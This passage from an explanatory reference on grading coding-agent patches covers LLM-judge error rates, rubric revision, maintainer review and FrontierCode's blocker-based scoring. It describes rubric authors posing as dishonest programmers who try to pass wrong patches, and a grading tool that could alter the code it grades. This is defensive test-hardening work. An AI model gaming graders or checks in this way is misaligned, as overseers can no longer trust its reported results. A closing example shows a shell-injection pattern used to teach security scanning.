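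The evidence covers only Python projects, mostly small fixes, and one pair of models. Test results are only pass or fail, so they can support the order of the scores but not the distances between them, and a patch scored 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as complete as one scored 0.4.

### Having developers revise the rubric

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) evaluated patches for bugs found at Google by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as reading memory before the program has stored a value there. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the bug report and the original fix and drafted a rubric with the root cause, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer revised the draft, and another checked the changes. A language model then used the rubric to label each patch valid or invalid instead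 of calculating a score.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting text. They removed needless constraints from 31, such as a requirement that changes be minimal. In 10, they loosened requirements that fitted the original fix too closely, and in 9 they corrected factual errors. They added material to only three, although deleting text can't repair a rubric that omits something important.

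To test the result, three of the researchers labelled 115 patches and discussed any disagreements. All the patches had already passed the test that reproduced the bug, but the researchers judged 71 of them invalid. The published rates imply these errors:

| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected, out of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Original fix, without a rubric | 7 | 29 |
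| The model's draft rubric | 15 | 19 |
| The revised rubric | 3 | 22 |

Revising the rubrics greatly reduced the false rejects but not the false accepts. The judge still rejected 49 of the 71 invalid patches, all of which had passed a test.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.38 with the draft rubrics to 0.57 with the revised ones. On the 81 patches where the three people had agreed from the start, it rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

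These figures probably overstate how well the revised rubrics work, because the people who labelled the patches also used them. If a revised rubric contained a mistake, both the judge and the people could have followed it and agreed on the wrong answer.

Sharing a rubric makes human raters more consistent. In an earlier trial with 52 patches, three raters who had each written their own rubrics agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31. Three new raters who shared carefully written rubrics reached 0.66. Some of the apparent disagreement about patches is therefore disagreement about what the task requires, which a shared rubric settles before anyone looks at the patch.

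The judge can also draw on a search of the repository. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the original fix and has it write two to four questions, such as whether other parts of the code could break. Agents search the repository for answers, and the model then judges the patch. This can uncover problems in code that the diff doesn't show. The method reached an AUC of 0.81 on patches from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 without exploration. The rubric studies used different patches, so comparing their results with these wouldn't show which method is better. The method needs an original fix for every task.

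### What a rubric costs

Gerek and colleagues paid a median of $0.25 in model fees for each rubric and half a cent for each judgement. Most of the cost came from the agent's exploration, which took a median of 27 steps. Without the provider's discount for text it has already processed, the same rubric would cost about $1.16.

At the average price of $0.28, rubrics for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $140. Because the rubrics are reusable, judging another agent's patches would add only about $2.60. Raghavendra and colleagues paid a similar price of $0.29 per task to write a rubric and mark 16 patches, compared with $0.52 to write tests and run them on the same patches.

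Having developers revise the rubrics is far more expensive. Shi and colleagues haven't measured how long it takes, but if two developers each spent ten minutes on every rubric, 500 rubrics would take about 167 hours in total. The expense is easier to justify when many patches will be graded against the same rubric, or when rejecting a valid patch would have serious consequences.

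## Measuring the errors of a language-model judge

Anyone who plans to rely on a judge's scores should first try it on patches whose correctness they already know. A trial has five steps:

1. Collect correct and wrong patches from the agents and kinds of task that the judge will grade. Some of the wrong ones should pass the existing tests, since a judge that only repeats the tests' verdicts adds nothing to them.
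2. Have two people label each patch independently and settle their disagreements. If they think a passing patch is wrong, they should confirm it with a counterexample, an input on which the patched program misbehaves.
3. Remove the agent's name and any test results, and shuffle the patches, so that neither the people nor the judge can go by the source.
4. Run the judge several times on every patch, with the prompt and settings it will have in real use.
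5. Count the false accepts, the false rejects and the verdicts that change between runs.

### From a table of verdicts to Cohen's kappa

Suppose people have labelled 100 patches, and one run of the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong patches | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge rejects 6 of the 60 correct patches (10%) and accepts 16 of the 40 wrong ones (40%). Because there are only 40 wrong patches, the 95% confidence interval for the false-accept rate is wide, from about 26% to 55%.

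The judge agrees with the people on 54 + 24 = 78 patches, but some of that agreement is luck. A judge that accepted 70 patches at random would, on average, accept 42 of the correct ones and reject 12 of the wrong ones, and so agree with the people on 54. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

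A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Both figures depend on the mix of patches. If 90 of the 100 patches were correct and the judge kept the same error rates, it would agree with the people on 87 patches, but kappa would fall to 0.41. A judge that accepted every patch would agree on 90 and have a kappa of 0. Any report of percentage agreement should therefore include the two error rates.

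*SWE-ABS* reports that its judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 code variants when deciding whether each behaved differently from the original fix. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.96 if there were 50 variants of each kind, but about 0.79 if there were 95 of one kind and 5 of the other.

### Error rates on SWE-bench Verified

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from 35 public submissions made with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program that can run different models. Each judge saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch. Test results served as the labels. The error rates below are medians across the 35 submissions. The last column comes from judging a subset of the patches again later.

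| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected | Same verdict when judged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 90.5% |

Gemini was the most consistent of the three, yet it accepted about two thirds of the failing patches. Taking the majority verdict of repeated judgements can remove random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

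The error rates also varied between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failing patches from one submission and 69% from another. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Li found that the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half.

This makes it risky to reuse error rates measured on an older agent. The usual correction for a judge's errors is:

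share of correct patches = (share accepted − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate)

If the judge accepts 70% of a new agent's patches, the rates from the small table imply that (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.40) = 60% of the patches are correct. But if the new agent's wrong patches are more convincing, and the judge accepts 60% of those instead of 40%, the same 70% overall acceptance rate means that only a third of the agent's patches are correct.

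Li tried this correction on 20 pairs of agent versions with each of the three judges. It made the estimated difference between the versions less accurate in 59 of the 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Uncorrected scores can also be misleading. After one change to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, its test results fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini scored it 8.0 points higher and GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher. A team comparing two versions should therefore label a sample of patches from both.

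These rates come from a single-author preprint, and an independent human review of the patches is still pending. They also don't carry over to every kind of code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency on short, self-contained functions, where its five models often rejected correct code and more elaborate prompts made this worse. A judge's bias therefore has to be measured on the kind of work it will grade.

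### Verifying single criteria

A rubric judge checks an output against many separate criteria instead of making one overall judgment. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one criterion and a human label recording whether the output meets that criterion.

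Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and come from three existing benchmarks: ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II. The other 843 concern coding and come from OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions while working in a repository. For the coding items, the judge reads the complete record of the agent's work, including its messages and tool calls, instead of just a patch. Hired annotators and a separate internal group labelled every item. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, and then resolved their disagreements on the rest.

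Peng and colleagues scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Random answers score 50 on this measure.

| | Research reports | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the output | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Human labellers, compared with the final labels | 94.5 | 90.5 |

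The best models were about as accurate as the people, but they would still misjudge about one criterion on average in a coding rubric with ten. Real rubrics may be harder to judge, because the researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Averaged over all 18 models, coding results were worst for criteria about tool use (76.8) and about system and project rules (77.3). Criteria about planning and about the requested outcome both averaged around 80. In one example, based on a real case, the agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a secret key, and the agent refuses but explains that a rule forbids it. The judge had to decide whether the agent kept its instructions hidden. It answered yes because the agent had refused to give the key, although the agent had just disclosed the rule.

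That judge treated partial compliance as full compliance. The other common error was to add requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. These three models made mostly different mistakes, so combining their verdicts might reduce errors. However, when Li took the majority verdict of three judges on patches, the average error in comparing versions was 4.3 points, compared with 2.9 to 5.1 for the single judges.

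Peng and colleagues also tested six models with different settings on a fifth of the benchmark:

- Putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every model's accuracy on coding, often by ten points or more. The judge used by Gerek and colleagues receives a whole rubric at once, although it reads a short diff, so it may lose less.
- A stricter prompt raised the coding score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore harm another.
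- Taking the majority of several runs helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five.

### Changing the order or the wording

Some changes to the judge's input should never alter its verdict, such as swapping the order of two candidates it is comparing. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 26 models choose between a correct and a wrong answer to programming-contest problems, with each pair shown in both orders. For some models, accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. A model with a 14-point difference must have changed its choice on at least 14% of the pairs.

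Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.1%, and the least affected by the order of the solutions. The figures come from 2025 models judging contest solutions, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Checking for order effects is still useful. A grader that compares patches can judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when its choice changes.

Scoring each answer separately avoids the order effect but often produces ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score answers from 1 to 5, most of the models gave both answers the same score in roughly half of the pairs.

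Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested whether models still accept correct code after a rewrite that preserves its behaviour. They took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and rewrote each one, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

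Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers didn't have the models judge the unchanged functions again. GPT-4-turbo could also tell harmless changes from harmful ones to some extent, since it rejected 97% of the Python functions after a tool had inserted a bug. But its judgments of new code agreed poorly with the tests, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

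The same experiment is easy to repeat with a current judge. An evaluator can rename a few local variables in each patch, run the judge several times on both versions, and check whether the verdict differs more often between the two versions than between runs on the same version.

### What a judge can't see in a diff

In django-13670, Django had to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One patch did this with `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. Python's built-in `format` would turn the year 476 into `0476`, and the last two characters would be `76`, as required. But the patched file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. Someone who reads only the diff can't know this.

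Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, use this example to show the value of exploring the repository. They gave models the original fix and 200 patches by an agent, half of them correct, and asked whether each patch would get the same test results as the fix:

| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
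| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explore the repository and read the tests | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explore, and justify the verdict step by step | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access alone helped Sonnet a little and Opus hardly at all. Most of the improvement came from a form that required the judge to state what each patch changes and trace what each test would do. The form forces the judge to look up functions such as `format` instead of guessing what they do. The extra accuracy took about 40 steps per patch instead of a single call.

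None of these judges could run the project's code. Opus's remaining errors included assuming what a function does without tracing it and guessing the behaviour of outside libraries from their names. Running the code could settle many such questions.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, lets its judges build a patched project and run its grading program. People reviewed the cases in which the judges and the program disagreed. They added tests for incomplete repairs, replaced checks that assumed the structure of the original fix, and corrected the judges' rubrics where the judges were wrong. Only the program determines the final score, so the judges' errors don't affect it directly. The review shows that judges can help find faults in tests, but it doesn't measure how much running the code improves the judges' accuracy.

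### When the tests used as labels are wrong

Test results are the easiest labels to get for checking a judge, but they can count a good judge's correct decisions as errors. Suppose 100 patches pass the tests and 20 of them are wrong, about the share that *SWE-ABS* found among leading agents' passing patches. A perfect judge would reject those 20, and a comparison with the tests would count them as false rejects. A judge that accepted all 100 would appear to make no mistakes. When tests are too strict and fail a correct patch, a judge that accepts the patch is marked as making a false accept.

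Li estimated the size of this problem by giving another model, GPT-5.5, the original fix and its tests but not the results. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 86 of 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected, and for 41 of 175 failing patches that most had accepted. Faulty tests may therefore account for nearly half of the apparent false rejects in that sample. They probably don't explain most of the false accepts, because adjusting for the contradicted results lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 points. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

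Using a judge to check the tests has the same weakness. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra's verdicts as the reference for checking newly generated tests. Of the patches Astra considered correct, the first versions of these tests failed 68.0% from one model and 80.9% from another. These figures show how often the tests and the judge disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

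People need to examine a sample of the patches on which the judge and the tests disagree, and also some on which they agree, since both can miss the same bug. Even then, some labels will remain uncertain. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models judged some passing patches wrong and gave counterexamples. Two of the researchers checked 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts. One considered 10 incorrect, and the other 12.

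In the study by Shi and colleagues, the judge accepted 22 invalid patches, and the human raters had also disagreed at first on 14 of them. Marking disputed labels and calculating the error rates with and without them is therefore useful. A judge that errs on undisputed patches isn't ready to grade, but if its errors are mainly on disputed ones, it may need a clearer rubric.

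## Maintainer review and graders that combine several checks

A project may reject a patch that passes every test, perhaps because the patch ignores the project's conventions or repeats existing code. Maintainers make that decision, so an evaluator can ask them to review patches. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

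The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5. The reviews worked like this:

1. METR removed leftover debugging files from each patch and uploaded it to a private copy of the project, as the code stood at the time of the issue.
2. It handed out the patches in rounds, with each issue appearing at most once per round, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written them.
3. The maintainers reviewed each patch as they would a real pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes.
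4. When they requested changes, they gave the main reason: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor.
5. They also estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks a project runs on every proposed change, because these checks no longer worked on the old code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

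According to the counts for each model, 265 of the 296 patches had passed the benchmark's tests. In its main results, METR treated every failing patch as rejected. The maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches to check that assumption.

### The original fixes as a baseline

METR also resubmitted 47 of the original fixes without identifying them. The maintainers accepted only about 68%, although their projects had merged all 47. A perfect agent might therefore fall well short of 100% with these reviewers, so METR divides each agent's result by the result for the original fixes:

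adjusted rate = agent's acceptance rate / acceptance rate of the original fixes

If the maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of the tasks, the agent's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every original fix passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the agents' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

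The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 original fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would adjust the raw 34% to between 63% and 43%. The maintainers may also have recognised some fixes from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would make the baseline too high and the agents' adjusted rate too low.

The maintainers rated about 85% of the original fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so their objections to these fixes seem to have been mostly small. When METR repeated its analysis with that 80% threshold in place of acceptance, the agents' scores again fell by roughly half. Minor objections therefore don't explain the gap.

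The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so its larger gap may reflect that reviewer's standards as much as the project's.

METR also expressed the difference in terms of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover too narrow a range of lengths to measure horizons well.

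The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that hadn't led the field at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

### Why maintainers refused passing patches

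The 24.2 points are not a false-accept rate for the tests, because only some of the refused patches were wrong. Others did what the issue asked and were refused only for poor code. Anyone who uses maintainers to check a test suite should record the reason for each refusal, since a refusal for poor code doesn't show that a test is missing.

Patches failed for different reasons from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches had bugs or didn't solve the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only code-quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

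METR doesn't conclude that these agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their patches after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. All the runs used the same agent program, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, so the gap may be different for current agents.

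In an earlier review, METR's own staff compared test results with their judgement of one model's patches for 18 tasks. The original fixes for those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. The two sets of results are hard to compare because an agent has many more chances to make a mistake in a 500-line change.

### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of these issues (3.7%). OpenAI's February audit, by contrast, found defects in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

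Both results can be correct because the samples were so different. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check in three projects, and METR notes that it didn't select them at random. Even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

The reviewers also answered different questions. Suppose a test requires a function name that the issue doesn't mention, and an agent's patch uses another name and mishandles empty input. OpenAI's engineers would call the task defective because of the required name. A maintainer would refuse the patch because of the empty input, so METR would not count the test's rejection of it as a false reject.

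Correcting for the 3.7% hardly changed METR's results. If tests wrongly reject patches more often than that, the agents' acceptance rates should be higher and the real gap is smaller.

### Maintainers' standards as written criteria

Direct review takes a maintainer's time for every new patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers instead wrote down their standards once. The benchmark came from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

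More than 20 developers created FrontierCode's 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The total is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If a maintainer could review a patch in 15 minutes, they could review 160 patches in 40 hours. Each model attempts every task five times at each reasoning setting, so the written criteria would start to save time after 32 combinations of model and setting.

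The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and has to infer the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. The grader then combines several kinds of check:

| Method | What the grader does | When the patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Adds the maintainer's test files to the patched project and runs them | Every test passes |
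| Adapted tests | Has a language model fit the tests or the application code to the patch's details, then runs the tests | Every adapted test passes |
| Commands | Runs a command, such as the project's build or style checks | The command finishes without an error |
| Reverse tests | Runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code | The tests fail |
| Scope checks | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits | The changes stay within the limits |
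| Judge | Has a language model review the diff against a written instruction | The model's score reaches a threshold |

### What a failed blocker does to a score

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if they would not merge a patch that failed it. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

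Suppose the maintainer of the expense tracker writes six criteria for the bug with the missing amount, and two agents submit patches:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application saves no expense without an amount | Yes | 3 | Met | Met |
| The project's existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Failed |
| The agent's new test fails on the unfixed code | No | 1 | Met | Met |
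| The patch changes only code that handles expenses | No | 1 | Met | Met |
| The patch reuses the project's function for checking forms | No | 2 | Failed | Met |
| New names follow the project's conventions | No | 1 | Met | Met |

Both patches meet criteria worth 8 of the 10 points. Patch A scores 0.8, but Patch B scores 0 because it broke an existing test, which is a blocker. In a rubric without blockers, Patch B would also score 0.8.

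An agent's average score therefore combines how often it passes with how good its passing patches are. Cognition reported on 30 June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks and passed 57.6% of the time. If both figures cover the same runs, its passing patches scored about 93% on average (53.8/57.6). Nearly all the points it lost were due to blockers, and the criteria for style and readability made little difference.

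A blocker doesn't have to concern behaviour. One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++, and asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in the project. The maintainer wants a warning with several lines to go through the function as a whole:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the error stream:

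```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test of the output gives the same result for both. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line's output would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, and Opus 4.8's patches failed because of it.

Whether that fault deserves a zero is debatable. The request asked for the new function to handle every warning, which supports the maintainer, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed the line later. METR's reviewers refused about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, so a fault that leads one maintainer to reject a patch may be a minor complaint for another. Lu and colleagues don't report a comparable human baseline, such as the scores of ordinary contributors'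 patches.

### Fitting the tests to each patch

FrontierCode uses adapted tests to avoid failing correct patches over a name or the wording of a message. A tool called mutagent has a language model edit the tests to match the patch, and running the edited tests then determines the verdict. In pylint-4551, for example, mutagent could replace `get_annotation` in the test's import with whatever name the agent chose.

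If the agent had put the logic inside an existing function, there would be no helper to import, and the model would have to rewrite more of the test. The more it rewrites, the more easily it can remove the check that would have caught a mistake. Mutagent can also edit the application code, so it might repair the patch it is supposed to help grade.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent makes such errors. Aggarwal and Hu's loosening experiment suggests that the risk is real, since it also let failing patches through on tasks that neither model had flagged. A team building a similar tool could forbid changes to the expected results. It could also run each adapted test on the unfixed code and on a few patches known to be wrong, to check that they all still fail.

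### Checking the agent's own tests and the size of the change

METR's reviewers ignored missing tests, but maintainers of real projects usually want a test with each fix. FrontierCode checks the agent's tests by running them on the unpatched code. A test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. This check needs no model and takes little compute.

A test can also fail on the old code for the wrong reason. If it imports a function that the patch introduced, it will crash on the old code no matter what it checks. A stronger check would also run the agent's tests on a wrong patch that contains the new function. The method doesn't suit refactoring, because a good test for a refactoring should pass before and after the change.

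The scope checks look for unnecessary changes. The maintainer can list files that the patch may change, must not change or must delete, and can limit the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines and the number of files. A language model can also check whether a change stays inside a particular function. These limits make it harder for a sprawling patch to pass, but a limit that fits the reference solution too closely will reject good patches that solve the problem elsewhere in the code.

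### Attacking the rubric before using it

Each of these methods can produce false accepts or false rejects, so Lu and colleagues had the authors test every rubric before use:

1. The author explains the reason for each criterion.
2. The author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. Devin looks for further ways to do this.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too strict.
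4. The author writes four solutions meant to spread across the range from 0 to 100%, which shows whether the scores separate better work from worse.
5. An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher review the task and can send it back. For a random selection of tasks, researchers also solve the task themselves.

Most automatic test generators have no equivalent of the alternative solution in step 3. But a single alternative can reveal only some of the needless restrictions. Whoever writes the criteria also writes the alternative, and may make the same assumptions in both.

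Lu and colleagues describe the benefit of this work in two ways. At the start of their post, they claim a rate of false positives, which this reference calls false accepts, 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Later, they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The second claim would also cover false rejects and compare FrontierCode with more than one benchmark.

If another grader makes 10 false accepts and 10 false rejects on some set of patches, cutting only the false accepts by 81% would leave about 12 errors, while cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 4. According to the post, the result comes from an analysis of agent trajectories (records of the agents' work).

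Outsiders can't settle the question by regrading the patches, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Keeping them private makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training. Other developers can have their models evaluated, but they have to trust that Cognition's criteria are fair.

### Later versions and scores

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If these scores came from the same setting, it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50. A FrontierCode score therefore means little unless readers know which subset it covers.

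Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, in which a run also scores zero if the agent consulted an online source that contained the solution. Models ran in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score reflects the program as well as the model.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduces a new set of tasks from 55% more projects, including security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. Scores fell for all eight models that Cognition compares:

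| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates these models more clearly, with the gap between the best and worst growing from 10.7 points to 27.8. SWE-2, apparently a successor to Cognition's own SWE-1.7, dropped from third place to sixth, so the change doesn't seem to have favoured the company's model.

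The lower scores have several possible causes, because the tasks grew larger and the grading became stricter at the same time. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers, and each one, like each browser test, can fail a good patch by mistake. If each blocker had an independent 2% chance of doing so, going from 10 blockers to 14 would raise the share of good patches that score zero from about 18% to 25%.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The scope limits must then allow the second fix, or the grader will penalize the more thorough patch.

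Cognition also checked the projects' own fixes more closely. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. An automated check found a security flaw in one project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some of the merged changes would probably fail the new criteria, so FrontierCode's standards may now be stricter than the projects' own. Grading the merged changes with the same rubrics would measure the difference and give the benchmark a human baseline like METR's.

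## Checking maintainability and security with static analysis

Static analysis comes with most of its criteria already written, whereas maintainers have to write FrontierCode's criteria separately for each task. A static analyser is a program that reads source code without running it and reports places that match its rules, such as an unused variable. It can also measure the code, for example by counting the branches in a function. Like a rubric judge, it can often grade projects that no longer run, but it costs very little and normally gives the same result every time.

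Static analysis can't check whether a patch does what the user asked. If a patch to an expense tracker adds refunds to the total instead of subtracting them, the code may not break any of the analyser's rules. Static analysis can therefore only supplement a grader that checks behaviour.

### Counting the warnings a patch adds

Most repositories already contain warnings before an agent touches them, so the grader has to separate old warnings from new ones:

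1. It saves each file that the patch changes as it was before and after, and keeps track of renamed files.
2. It runs the same version of the tool, with the same rules, on both sets of files.
3. It matches the warnings by rule, file and surrounding code. Line numbers aren't enough, because a line added at the top of a file moves every warning below it.
4. It counts the warnings that appear only after the patch as new.
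5. It divides the number of new warnings by the number of lines the patch changed.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) uses this kind of before-and-after comparison to look for security flaws. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, also adjusts for the size of the change.

A grader should report both the number of new warnings and the rate per thousand changed lines. If one patch adds 3 warnings in 30 changed lines and another adds 6 in 600, the first has a higher rate (100 versus 10), but the second leaves twice as many warnings to deal with. An agent could also lower its rate by writing more lines than it needs.

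Scanning only the changed files misses some effects. For example, if an agent copies a function from an unchanged file, the tool won't detect the duplication. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows agents' code after merging, runs two security tools on the changed files at every commit and SonarQube, a code-quality tool, on the whole repository every week.

### Complexity, duplication and lint

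Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For an ordinary function, it equals the number of decisions plus one. This function from the expense tracker checks an expense before saving it:

```python
def check_expense(expense):
    if expense.amount is None:
        return "Enter an amount"
    if expense.amount < 0 and not expense.is_refund:
        return "Enter a positive amount"
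    for receipt in expense.receipts:
        if receipt.size > MAX_SIZE:
            return "Receipt is too large"
    return None
```

A function with three `if` statements, one `for` loop and one `and` has five decisions and a cyclomatic complexity of 6. Some tools don't count `and` and would give 5. A high number is a sign that the function is hard to test and change, though a long list of simple cases can also produce one.

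Three other measures are common:

- Duplication is the share of lines that belong to a block with a copy, or a near copy, elsewhere in the code. If a rule changes, a developer has to find and update every copy.
- Lint violations are breaches of coding conventions, such as long lines or badly formed names. Pylint, the Python checker, combines them into a score.
- The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity, the number of lines, and the number of operators and values into one score. Higher is better.

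### Following untrusted data

Security tools look for patterns that attackers can exploit. Suppose a web page lets a user restore a backup by name:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
archive = "/backups/" + name
subprocess.run("tar -xf " + archive, shell=True)
```

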